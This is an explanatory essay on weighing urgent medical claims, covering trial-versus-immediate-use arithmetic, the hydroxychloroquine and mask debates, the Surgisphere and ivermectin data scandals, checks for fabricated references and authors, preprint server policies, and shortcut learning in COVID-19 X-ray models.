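A treatment might save 200 lives a month if it works and lose 50 a month if it doesn't. If there is a 20% chance that it works, immediate use saves an average of 40 lives a month (20% of 200) and loses an average of 40 (80% of 50), so there is no net gain. At 50%, it saves 100 and loses 25, an average gain of 75 lives a month. Waiting one month for a trial gives up that month's average gain of 75 lives. If the trial gives the right answer, doctors will afterwards use the treatment only if it works, which saves an average of 100 lives a month instead of 75. The extra 25 a month makes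 up for the delay after three more months.

| Chance that the treatment works | Average lives saved per month by immediate use | Extra lives saved per month after a trial | Further months needed to repay a one-month trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | 75 | 25 | 3 |
| 80% | 150 | 10 | 15 |

If the claim has an 80% chance of being true, there is a good case for immediate use, because the epidemic might end before the trial had made up for its delay. At 20% or below, waiting for the trial does no harm on average. In between, the decision depends on how long the trial takes and how long the disease is likely to last. At 50%, the epidemic would have to continue for six months after a two-month trial for the trial to make up for the delay.

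The example assumes that nobody receives the treatment during the trial, but in a randomised trial some patients do. If all 10,000 patients joined one and half received the treatment, the trial month would still save 37.5 lives on average at a 50% chance, and the trial would make up for the lives lost by not treating the other half in six weeks. If only 2,000 patients went without the treatment as a comparison group, the average loss would fall to 15 lives, but this works only if enough patients agree to join a trial when they could have the treatment anyway.

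### The dispute over standards in an emergency

In April 2020 the ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman argued in *Science* against relaxing research standards for the pandemic. As Simmons (2020) summarises their case in *COVID-19 Treatments*, a crisis makes research harder to organise but does not make it easier to tell whether a drug works. They urged doctors to avoid unproven treatments that might interfere with recruitment to trials, and to join large studies instead of running small ones with no control group. London later told Inside Higher Ed that misleading evidence can be worse than none.

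They wanted research to be timely as well as rigorous. *Back to WHAT?* quotes their five conditions for a worthwhile study: it fills an important gap, has a rigorous design, follows an analysis plan fixed in advance, reports its results completely and can finish while those results are still useful. They complained that more than 18 North American trials, with over 75,000 planned participants, were testing hydroxychloroquine, which left fewer patients for trials of anything else.

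The waiting example shows why recruitment matters. Suppose everyone gets the treatment at once when the claim has a 50% chance of being right, and the trial then takes four months instead of one because few patients will join it. A harmful treatment would stay in use for three extra months, with 25 lives lost a month on average. Those 75 deaths would cancel the 75 lives gained by starting early.

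Dellsén's *Hurried Science and the Tracking Problem* takes a more relaxed view of some shortcuts. It separates those that specialists know about and understand from those they don't notice. Other scientists will give little weight to a drug trial that reports testing only ten people, but they will trust a result too much if the laboratory moved patients between groups after randomisation and didn't mention it. Dellsén gives the small hydroxychloroquine studies of early 2020 as an example of the first kind, because scientists knew how weak they were, but governments still acted on them. The distinction is still useful for an AI-run analysis, where even the authors may not know which shortcuts the system took.

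In *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*, Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues (2020) made the best-known case for acting on incomplete evidence. They accepted that the evidence on masks was sparse and contested. In one analysis that pooled ten influenza trials, mask groups had 22% fewer infections, but the uncertainty ranged from 49% fewer to 20% more. Greenhalgh and colleagues argued for masks anyway, because masks were cheap, might save many lives and seemed to have few drawbacks.

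In *Science, society, and policy in the face of uncertainty*, Martin, Hanna and colleagues (2020) doubted that there was so little to lose from public mask-wearing. People might wear masks badly or keep less distance from others. Masks make communication harder for people who rely on lip-reading, and employers might use them to justify crowded workplaces. The researchers also warned that governments could find a mandate hard to reverse, and that even voluntary advice could become a rule if bus companies or shops enforced it.

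Greenhalgh (2020) replied to an earlier version of this critique in *Face coverings for the public*, arguing that several of the harms were speculative and that caution applies to doing nothing as well as to acting. Most trials had tested whether masks protect the wearer, but the main question was whether they protect other people. Greenhalgh also noted that governments do not usually test mass measures such as school closures in randomised trials.

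Greenhalgh's estimate of the benefit also depended on an assumption that takes a minute to check, that face coverings protect their wearers as well as they protect other people. The estimate drew on a model in which the epidemic would shrink if 60% of people wore coverings that blocked 60% of transmission. Greenhalgh put the spread without any measures at 2.4 new infections per case. By the simplest calculation, coverings that protected only other people would reduce this to about 1.5 (2.4 × 0.64), and the epidemic would still grow. If they protected their wearers equally well, the figure would fall to 0.98 (2.4 × 0.64 × 0.64), and the epidemic would shrink. Coverings could still have been worth recommending without that assumption, since slower spread also saves lives.

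London and Kimmelman wrote mainly about how to study drugs, and Greenhalgh about whether to recommend a public health measure, so their positions are largely compatible. Both camps in the mask debate wanted more research, but they disagreed about how large the hidden harms were and whether governments could reverse the policy. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2021), in *Arguments about face masks and Covid-19 reflect broader methodologic debates*, identify another disagreement, over whether "no evidence" means no randomised trials or no evidence of any kind. For drugs, the most important issue is whether early use makes it harder to find out if they work. Masks used no hospital beds and took no patients away from drug trials, so acting early was easier to defend for masks than for an unproven drug. It was also easier to defend for voluntary advice than for a mandate.

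### Hydroxychloroquine, March to June 2020

On March 28, 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised hydroxychloroquine and a closely related malaria drug, chloroquine, for patients in hospital with COVID-19. By law, it first had to conclude that it was reasonable to believe that the drugs "may be effective", that their benefits outweighed their risks and that no adequate alternative existed. In its letter of authorisation, the FDA (2020) described the evidence behind other countries' use of the drugs as "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data". The drugs had acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 patients in China didn't specify its comparison group. In a French study, 20 treated patients had less virus after six days than an untreated group, but patients had not been randomly assigned to the two groups.

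Delay could have caused great harm, since there was no approved treatment. The harm from acting on a false claim was less clear. Doctors had long experience with both drugs and knew they could disturb the heart's rhythm, but nobody had studied their safety in COVID-19. Doctors were already giving them to many COVID-19 patients, which had made the drugs harder to get for trials and for people who took them for other conditions. Releasing stockpiled drugs could have eased the shortage even if they did nothing against COVID-19.

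The FDA's documents give no estimate of the chance that the drugs worked. On the invented figures used earlier, a drug that had passed one screen would have a 7.5% chance, well below the 20% at which immediate use breaks even. But with a base rate of 3% instead of 1%, the chance would be about 20%. Because the decision depends on a number nobody could estimate reliably, there is a strong case for using the drugs in trials. Near the break-even point, a trial gives up almost no benefit on average.

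The FDA did part of this by encouraging trials and limiting the authorisation to patients who could not join one. Its letter did not require hospitals to report what happened to those patients, but allowed for such a requirement if the government set up a reporting system. That system came later and collected few reports. In its memorandum explaining the revocation, the FDA (2020) said that the national stockpile had dispensed about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine to state and local authorities by May 22, while doctors had reported outcomes for only 1,763 patients by May 26. The FDA did not know how many courses had reached hospitals, so these figures don't give a reporting rate. Nearly 32% of the reported patients had died, but without a comparison group this could not show whether the drug had helped, harmed or done nothing.

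Safety reports had a similar problem. By May 6 the FDA had found 109 cases of serious heart problems in COVID-19 patients who had taken either drug, 25 of them fatal. Most of these patients had also taken another drug that affects heart rhythm. The FDA could not calculate a rate because it didn't know how many people had taken the drugs.

One of the FDA's reasons for revoking the authorisation came from a check that needed no new patients. The early papers had compared the total amount of drug in the lungs with the concentration that stopped the virus in a dish. In a review dated May 15, the FDA's pharmacologists concluded that this comparison was wrong because the figure from the dish referred to free drug in the surrounding fluid. The recommended doses would leave far too little free drug in the lungs to stop the virus, and doses large enough to do so would be toxic. The pharmacologists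 added that the drugs might still help by calming the immune system. They had re-examined papers the FDA had relied on in March, so the check was worth attempting before the stockpile began shipping the drugs.

Undoing the decision was legally simple. The FDA revoked the authorisation on June 15, 79 days after issuing it and ten days after RECOVERY, a large British trial, reported no benefit. But because the drug was already in wide use, stopping required more evidence. According to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, the committee had seen slightly more deaths with hydroxychloroquine by May 13, among 4,200 patients. The difference could have been due to chance, and the committee let the trial continue partly because the result had to be strong enough to change treatment around the world.

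The FDA maintained that its decision had been reasonable on the evidence available in March. That evidence met a low legal standard, but it was better suited to justifying a trial. The FDA itself noted in June that an emergency authorisation requires more than the uncertainty that justifies continuing a trial. The case for limiting the drugs to trials did not depend on hindsight, because the Infectious Diseases Society of America had recommended this on April 11, two weeks after the authorisation. *Lessons learned from the conduct of inpatient clinical trials in a pandemic* later gave similar advice for future pandemics.

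*Is Machine Learning a Better Way to Identify COVID-19 Patients*, published that November, used an algorithm to pick out patients whom hydroxychloroquine might help, in a study of 290 patients at six US hospitals. In the selected group, adjusted survival was 83% with the drug and 51% without it. But doctors had not assigned the treatment at random, the estimate was imprecise, and the drug made no detectable difference across all 290 patients. RECOVERY had also already made any claim of benefit from the drug less likely to be true. The paper suggested that the selected group might be worth studying in a trial, which was the most the evidence could justify.

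## Confirming that the data, authors and references are real

Once officials know how much depends on an urgent claim, the quickest check is whether the data, authors and references behind it are real. A reader can look up the references and authors in an hour or so, ask who holds the data the same day, and compare the main numbers with public records in a day or two. None of this needs new patients, and most of it needs little specialist knowledge. In 2020 such checks led two leading medical journals to retract papers within weeks, but by then regulators had halted drug trials because of one of the papers.

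### Looking up the references

The basic check is to search for a reference's title, find the paper and read enough of it to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. About a quarter of references in medical journals contain some mistake, such as a wrong year, although the cited paper exists, so a faulty reference is not necessarily invented. An invented reference has a title that matches no paper anywhere.

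Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) searched for invented references by computer and reported the results in a research letter in *The Lancet*, *Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers*. Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, had a personal reason to look. In a Chinese-language interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, Topaz described using a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checking every reference. A journal editor still queried one, which turned out not to exist.

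*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (CIDRAP, 2026) describes how a team used software to check the references in nearly 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The software used the identifier given for each reference to fetch a record, then compared the record with the reference. Where they differed, filters removed harmless mismatches, such as shortened titles, and the software searched four databases for the remaining references. The team counted a reference as an ordinary error if the cited paper turned up under a different identifier, and as invented if the paper turned up nowhere.

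Among 97.1 million references that the software could verify, it found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with an invented reference | Invented references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (end of the year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The widely reported twelvefold rise refers to the last column. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

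When people checked the software's results, 91% were right, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 references were false alarms. The count could also be too low, because the papers contained about 29 million other references that the software did not verify. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) mentions *Nature*'s much larger estimate that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI.

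The audit did not test whether AI writing tools, the obvious explanation, caused the rise. Topaz told 林 that the study established the problem but not its cause. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may have become busier, and changes in which journals the archive includes could also have raised the rate. The audit found two people who were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 invented references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria.

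The team's argument from timing is suggestive but loose. They reason that AI-assisted papers would start appearing in mid-2024, when the rate began to climb steeply, because chatbots became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and papers take 100 to 200 days to publish. But a paper written with a chatbot at the end of 2022 could have been published by mid-2023. The dates fit only if most authors started using chatbots about a year after they appeared, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

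When the audit was done, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one member of the audit team works. That figure will probably fall, because many of the papers were only months old and corrections are often slow. But for someone judging a claim this week, the lack of a correction notice is not evidence that a paper's references are real.

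Clean references are also weak evidence of careful work. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of biomedical papers in December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing, yet the audit found an invented reference in fewer than 1 in 250 papers a few weeks later, so nearly all AI-assisted papers would pass a reference check.

A spot check of three references will also miss most papers that contain invented ones. In the worst case Topaz described, a 2025 surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were invented, so looking up three at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. If two of 30 are invented, looking up three gives a 19% chance of finding at least one. Checking all 30, which takes perhaps half an hour, is better, as is starting with those the argument depends on.

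A result may still be right even if one of its references is invented, as Topaz's own experience suggests, but no author read that source. If the invented paper was the only evidence that a dose is safe, there is no evidence for the dose's safety. Review articles need particular care because doctors who write treatment guidelines rely on them. They also had 57% more invented references per paper than other articles, partly because their reference lists are longer.

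### Looking up the authors

In April 2020 a preprint on SSRN linked low vitamin D to deaths from COVID-19. Monash Lens' *Retraction inaction* describes the preprint's data as bogus and its authors as "mysterious". The *British Medical Journal* and the British Heart Foundation cited the preprint, two British newspapers reported it, and it stayed online for two months.

AI has since made it easy to invent authors. Language models tend to repeat the same names when asked to make up an expert, and Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen are two of the most common. Maiberg (2026) reports in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* that researchers from Samsung and the University of Warsaw searched academic databases for such names. They found 1,655 records by these "ghost" authors on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. The records named journals that do not exist and gave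 false publication dates.

Each record had a working digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code that most people associate with a published paper. Anyone with a free Zenodo account can create one. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, two widely used search engines for papers, index the records without verifying them. ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, had whole research groups whose members did not exist. A DOI, a search result and a profile page together are therefore not proof that an author is real.

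It is better to check an author through their institution than by name alone, since a common name such as Marcus Chen belongs to real people who may have nothing to do with the paper. A reader can look for a staff page on the university's or hospital's own website, older papers with different co-authors, and an email address listed by the institution, then write to ask a question about the study. A missing staff page is weak evidence that an author is fake, particularly for a junior doctor at a small hospital, but if none of the authors reply, that is a reason to wait before relying on the study.

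openRxiv's rule that authors must be verifiable human beings addresses this problem. It cannot deal with real and respected scientists who put their names to data they have never seen.

### Surgisphere

Surgisphere was a small company in Illinois that said it held electronic records of hospital patients from around the world. In the spring of 2020 its owner, Sapan Desai, and several academic co-authors used those records for three studies of COVID-19.

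The earliest of the three was an April preprint on ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, it reported that 0.7% of patients given ivermectin had died, compared with 18.6% of the others. On May 1 the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) published a study of 8,910 patients in 169 hospitals, which found that two common types of blood pressure drug did not make COVID-19 more dangerous, although some doctors had feared they would. On May 22 *The Lancet* published the largest study, which covered 96,032 patients on six continents and linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to about 30% more deaths and to abnormal heart rhythms.

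The *Lancet* paper had immediate effects. The World Health Organization (WHO) paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine part of Solidarity, its international treatment trial. The British medicines regulator asked researchers to stop recruiting for every hydroxychloroquine trial in the country. France halted trials and changed its advice to doctors.

James Watson, a statistician at a research unit in Bangkok, was working on a trial of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine to prevent infection in health workers, with 40,000 planned participants. He told Swan, in *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*, that the order to suspend the trial arrived a few hours after the paper came out.

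When Watson's group read the paper that had stopped their trial, they first noticed an ordinary statistical weakness. Doctors were giving the drug to very sick patients as a last resort, and the analysis had not adjusted properly for how ill each patient was. The group then noticed that the paper listed only four authors for a study of hundreds of hospitals, had no acknowledgements, and named continents but no countries.

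Watson sent these concerns to Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University with a widely read blog. A reader commented on the blog that the paper reported more deaths in Australia than had occurred in Australian hospitals. Joshua Davis, who headed the Australasian Society for Infectious Diseases, contacted the large Australian hospitals that had treated COVID-19. None had heard of Surgisphere or given it data.

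The authors replied that they had put an Asian hospital in the Australian group by mistake, and *The Lancet* prepared to print a correction. Watson and his colleagues thought the journal should investigate instead, so they wrote an open letter, and about 150 people offered to sign it within 12 hours. The letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson, Adler and colleagues, 2020), listed ten problems. It also reported that the authors had refused to name the contributing hospitals, and that Mandeep Mehra, the lead author, had turned down a request for the data, saying that agreements with governments and hospitals did not allow sharing.

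| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1 | *NEJM* publishes the study of blood pressure drugs |
| May 22 | *The Lancet* publishes the hydroxychloroquine study, and trials begin to stop |
| May 28 | Watson and colleagues post their open letter |
| June 2 | Both journals warn readers that the data are in doubt |
| June 3 | WHO says the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial will resume |
| June 4 | Both journals retract the papers |

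The *Lancet* paper was retracted after 13 days and the *NEJM* paper after 34. *COVID-19 therapeutics* gives dates one day later for both the WHO's decision and the *Lancet* retraction. An attempted audit ended the dispute. Wise reported in *Data transparency* that the academic authors had announced an independent review, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, again citing confidentiality. The co-authors then asked for the retractions because they could no longer vouch for the data. In their letter to *NEJM*, the authors said that not all of them had had access to the raw data.

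Referees might have exposed the problem before publication by asking each co-author, "Have you seen the patient records?" Watson suspected that the authors' good reputations and competent clinical writing had helped the papers through review, but neither journal published its referees' reports. Elizabeth Loder, head of research at *The BMJ*, told Wise that referees and editors struggle to detect carefully fabricated data, and that the papers were retracted quickly because so many people were reading them.

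The *NEJM* paper shows how uneven that attention was. Its worst contradictions were with publicly available data, so anyone could have found them on May 1. Watson's group read it closely only after their letter to *The Lancet*, because the paper was outside their field and had not stopped their trial.

The WHO's temporary pause was easier to defend than a lasting change of policy, because it could be undone and because continuing to enrol patients would have done harm if the drug had really been killing them. The trial's safety committee also reviewed deaths among the trial's own randomly assigned patients, which were better evidence than Surgisphere's records, and found no reason to change the trial. But a pause of days can set a trial back by longer than the pause itself. Watson explained to Swan that prevention trials have to be running in the right place when a wave of infections arrives,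 and some of the European sites in his trial had already started too late for the first wave.

The fact that the data were unreliable did not mean that hydroxychloroquine worked, and the RECOVERY trial soon found no benefit from it. Showing that a study's data cannot be trusted only removes that study from the evidence about the claim.

### Numbers that cannot be right

Some reported numbers are arithmetically impossible. Suppose a paper says that 25 patients rated their breathlessness on a scale of whole numbers and that the average was 3.47. The total of their scores must be a whole number, and dividing a whole number by 25 always gives a multiple of 0.04. A total of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so no set of 25 scores can average 3.47.

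Brown and Heathers (2017) named this check in *The GRIM Test*. They applied it to 71 psychology papers with suitable numbers, and about half had at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 of the papers and received nine sets. All nine confirmed a reporting error, but only three papers needed extensive correction. An impossible average is therefore a reason to ask for the data, though it often has an innocent explanation. In the example, 3.47 would be possible if six of the 25 patients had left the question blank, since 66 divided by 19 rounds to 3.47.

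The test becomes less effective as groups grow. An average given to two decimal places has 100 possible endings, and a group of *n* people can produce only *n* of them if *n* is below 100. The test would therefore catch about 75% of randomly invented averages for a group of 25 people, 20% for a group of 80, and none for a group of 100 or more. It also fails if each person's score is itself an average of several answers. The same check works for percentages, since every percentage in a group of 40 patients has to be a multiple of 2.5.

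For a large database like Surgisphere's, comparing the data with outside figures is more useful. The letter to *NEJM*, *Expression of concern regarding data integrity and results*, relied mostly on government counts.

| Surgisphere's figures | Outside figures |
|---|---|
| 346 confirmed patients in three Turkish hospitals by March 15 | 191 confirmed cases in all of Turkey by March 18 |
| 706 confirmed patients in seven British hospitals by March 15 | No London borough had more than 100 confirmed cases |
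| People over 80 had about 5 times the odds of death of children under 10 | In a French study, people over 80 had about 76 times the odds of people under 20 |

The Turkish comparison is the most damaging, because three hospitals cannot have more confirmed patients than the whole country. The British figures average 101 patients per hospital, which is very hard to believe but not impossible, since a hospital can take patients from several boroughs. The age comparison uses different age groups, but the letter argues that this could not explain a fifteenfold gap.

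The *Lancet* paper had similar problems. For its data to be real, its African hospitals would have had to treat about 25% of the continent's known cases and record 40% of its deaths, with electronic heart monitoring that few of those hospitals had. Patients on different continents were also suspiciously alike. Estimates based on few deaths are imprecise, and the uncertainty range around the Australian result was so narrow that it would have required about twice as many deaths as the paper reported.

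Official counts can be wrong, especially early in an outbreak when tests are scarce, so a genuine hospital study might find more cases than a ministry has recorded. That is a good reason to telephone a few hospitals, as Davis did, before concluding that the data are false. Comparing a dataset with official counts is also less likely to expose one invented with AI, because a model given the counts can generate patients to match them.

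### Ivermectin and the records of individual patients

In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and several colleagues posted a preprint on Research Square. It described a randomised trial of ivermectin for COVID-19 with 400 patients and 200 people who had been in contact with the disease. It reported that 2 of the 200 patients given ivermectin died, compared with 24 of the 200 not given it, a reduction of more than 90% that few drugs achieve for any severe infection.

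Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, read the preprint for a class assignment. As *The Guardian* reported in July 2021, he noticed that parts of the introduction seemed to be copied from elsewhere with some words swapped, with "severe acute respiratory syndrome" changed to "extreme intense respiratory syndrome". The authors had put the patient records on a file-sharing site behind a password, and Lawrence guessed that it was 1234.

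The records contradicted the paper. Some patients had died before the trial's stated starting date, and one had left hospital on June 31, a date that does not exist. The paper reported four deaths among patients with milder illness who had not received ivermectin, but the file had none. Nick Brown, a co-inventor of the GRIM test, found at least 79 records that appeared to be copies of other patients' records. Research Square withdrew the preprint on July 14, 2021, eight months after posting it. The faults do not show who made them or why, but they make the trial's result unreliable.

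By then reviewers had combined the trial with others. Suppose four sound trials each have 100 patients and eight deaths in each group, so the drug makes no difference. Adding Elgazzar's figures gives 34 deaths among 600 treated patients and 56 among 600 untreated ones. The combined result is 39% fewer deaths with treatment, and all of that apparent benefit comes from Elgazzar's trial.

The real analyses followed the same pattern. Hill and colleagues (2021) pooled 11 trials of moderate or severe COVID-19 and found 56% fewer deaths with ivermectin. They retracted that analysis and published a new one, *Ivermectin for COVID-19: Addressing Potential Bias and Medical Fraud*, which sorted the trials by quality. In the trials at low risk of bias, deaths were only 4% lower, and the uncertainty ranged from 44% lower to 66% higher. Removing one suspect trial explains only part of this change, because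 several of the remaining trials were also weak. The new result was too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit, but it gave no good reason to expect one.

The reviewers had followed the usual practice of working from the summary figures in each paper. In *The lesson of ivermectin*, published in *Nature Medicine* in September 2021, Lawrence, Meyerowitz-Katz and colleagues argued that this practice was the problem. They proposed that anyone pooling COVID-19 trials should request individual participant data, the anonymised record of each person in a study, and look through the data themselves. They also proposed that reviewers treat a trial as at high risk of bias, or leave it out, if its researchers will not provide the records.

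The best evidence for the proposal comes from Carlisle (2021), an editor who looked for false data in 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. He found false data in 44% of the trials for which he had individual records and in 2% of those for which he had only the paper. Part of that gap arose because the journal did not ask for records at random, and at first asked mainly when something looked wrong. Even so, most of the signs he used, such as repeated blocks of patients, cannot be seen in a table of averages.

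Patients' privacy is the most serious objection to sharing data. Removing names does not always make a record anonymous, since age, hospital and date of death may identify someone in a small town. *Open science saves lives*, a review of research practice during COVID-19, accepts that sharing data while protecting patients is difficult, especially in an emergency. But Robert Kiley of Wellcome, a research charity, told Wise that a paper with sensitive data should still say how others can apply to see them, typically through a committee. An auditor can also inspect records inside the hospital without taking a copy. Watson and colleagues had asked for less, starting with totals for each hospital. A list of the hospitals would have revealed nothing about any patient, so patient confidentiality could not explain why the authors withheld it.

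Requiring trial records can cause delays because data agreements can take months. A strict rule might also exclude an honest trial from a hospital with no one to prepare the files while admitting a well-funded one. In an emergency, reviewers could immediately publish a result from the trials whose records they have seen, then report separately how adding the other trials changes it. If the two results agree, the missing records matter little. If they disagree, as they would have for ivermectin, officials know which trial to ask about first. Checking the records can be quick, since finding a death dated before the trial began takes minutes once the file is open.

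Individual records can be false too. Elgazzar's file was easy to fault because somebody appeared to have copied and pasted patient records. An AI system can generate records for 400 different patients, with plausible ages and no impossible dates. For AI-assisted claims, a hospital's confirmation that it treated the patients is therefore more reassuring than a tidy file.

### What preprint servers turn away

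Preprint servers' usual screening would not have exposed these datasets, since screeners do not see patient records. But servers can refuse whole categories of paper or limit how many an author submits.

In the spring of 2020, bioRxiv stopped accepting papers that used computation alone to predict treatments for COVID-19. Richard Sever, one of its founders, told *Nature* that its screeners could not check the side effects of every drug or judge whether each model had any basis, and that such papers should be peer reviewed first. This argument was strong for claims that might lead patients to take a drug they already had at home. A screener can see within minutes that a paper contains no laboratory tests.

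The rule's drawback was that it excluded papers by type, so bioRxiv turned away careful predictions along with careless ones. Most predicted drugs fail when tested, but the laboratories best placed to test them were among bioRxiv's readers, and they could not test a useful drug they had not heard of. Journals were then accepting some COVID-19 papers within two weeks, which limited the delay for authors who could interest a journal. Others could post on a server with different rules. The ban did not cover the Surgisphere or Elgazzar preprints, which reported on patients and so looked like stronger evidence.

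arXiv's problem in 2026 was volume. Since October 1 each person has been able to submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once, with rejected papers counting towards the limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools, and reports that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests. Gault (2026) quotes a statement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks.

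The scientist Avasthi (2026) used that statement in a blog post against the cap to argue for dealing with those authors directly. The cap affects everyone, including a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years' work. Because it applies only to the person who submits, a paper mill can rotate submitters. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large scientific collaborations to legitimately do the same.

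Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education, about 4% more than in September. But October has one more day, and the daily rate rose only about 1%, compared with growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to tell whether the cap caused the slower growth. The total is also an imperfect measure of the cap's success. The cap was meant to save moderators' time, and it could do that by reducing the number of bad papers even if the total stayed the same.

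arXiv already had a more targeted penalty. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit careless AI-generated work. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the AI system telling the author to fill in the real numbers. This punishes the people responsible and needs little judgement about the science. It will also catch fewer people over time, because authors can run a reference checker before they submit.

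Avasthi would rather have servers reward evidence that the work took place. Papers that link to their raw data, code and a record of what AI tools did would go through quickly, and those that provide none of these would wait. This suits computer analyses of public data, where the files are easy to attach. Researchers studying a new disease in hospitals often cannot post their records, so a server adopting the idea in an emergency would need to accept other evidence from them, such as written confirmation from each hospital that it supplied the data.

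## Testing a predictive model on people it has not seen

A model built from genuine patient records can still fail to work. During the pandemic, researchers built hundreds of COVID-19 models. Diagnostic models were meant to detect the disease, for example from a chest scan or a cough, and prognostic models were meant to predict which patients would get worse or die. Many seemed highly accurate in the papers that introduced them, but their accuracy usually fell when other researchers tried them on new patients.

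Anyone judging such a claim can start with the paper, which should explain where the people with and without the disease came from and how the researchers kept the test data separate from the training data. Reading the paper for these details takes an hour or two. Researchers need new data to check whether the model works elsewhere, predicts risks accurately and beats a simpler method. In 2020 these checks usually took months, and sometimes years.

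### A model that recognises the hospital

Suppose a team trains a model to detect COVID-19 from 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative chest scans. Hospital A supplied 900 of the positive scans and 100 of the negative ones, and hospital B supplied the rest. The two hospitals label their scans in different lettering. A model that used only the lettering, and called every scan from hospital A positive and every scan from hospital B negative, would classify 1,800 of the 2,000 scans correctly, or 90%.

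The lettering is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the model's own data but has no real connection with the disease. Teams normally test a model on scans set aside at random before training, but that test would not expose the shortcut. Those scans would have the same mix of hospitals, so the model would score 90% again. Separate results for each hospital would expose it, because the model classifies all 100 healthy people at hospital A as positive and misses all 100 people who are ill at hospital B.

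At a third hospital, the lettering does not indicate who has COVID-19. If it looked like hospital B's, the model would classify every patient as negative. If 10% of the patients there had COVID-19, the model would miss every case and still be 90% accurate.

For this reason, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model in the example has an AUC of 0.9 on the combined scans from the first two hospitals and 0.5 on scans from the third.

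### What chest X-ray models had learned

Some real collections of X-rays were worse than this example. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of model that several teams had recently published. The positive images were 408 X-rays that other researchers had collected from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images were about 112,000 X-rays from a single American hospital. Since no source supplied both kinds, a model could have scored 100% just by telling the sources apart.

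The models did well on X-rays set aside from the same collection, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Valencia images, where the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. Those models also did badly on the other collection, so taking both groups from one region was not enough to prevent the problem.

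To find out what the models were using, the team mapped the parts of each X-ray that most affected the prediction. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. A map cannot prove that a feature matters, so the team swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. When the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

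The models probably picked up some real signs of disease too, since the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the performance. They tested their own reconstructions of published models, so their results do not prove that any particular published model relied on the letters. However, the published models had learned from similar data in a similar way.

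Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020, examined 61 in detail (62 in the version they published in 2021), and judged none of the models ready for clinical use.

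In the preprint, Roberts and colleagues rated 45 of the 61 papers at high risk of bias because of how they chose patients. Some had used children as the healthy comparison group. Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed* explains that a model trained on such data may only tell children from adults. About half of the papers used public collections to which anyone could contribute images, so nobody could confirm that a "COVID-19" image came from someone with the disease.

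A reader without expertise in AI can often find this fault by looking for a table that compares the ages, hospitals and dates of the two groups. Of the 37 papers that used deep learning, the method behind most image recognition, 26 did not describe the people in their training and test sets. In an emergency, a reader who finds no such table has reason enough to ask the authors for one before reading further.

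Some of these models might have worked despite the verdict. Roberts and colleagues had already excluded 215 other deep learning papers because the papers did not document their methods well enough. Some of the models in those papers may also have been sound, but doctors had no way to tell which.

### Leakage between training and testing

A test is also misleading if information from the test data reaches the model during training, which researchers call leakage. This can happen when one patient has several scans. Suppose 250 patients have four scans each and a team randomly puts 80% of the scans into the training set. For any scan in the test set, there is a 99% chance that the model has already trained on another scan of the same patient. The model can then do well by recognising the patient's ribs. The remedy is to keep all of a patient's scans in either the training set or the test set,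 as DeGrave and colleagues did.

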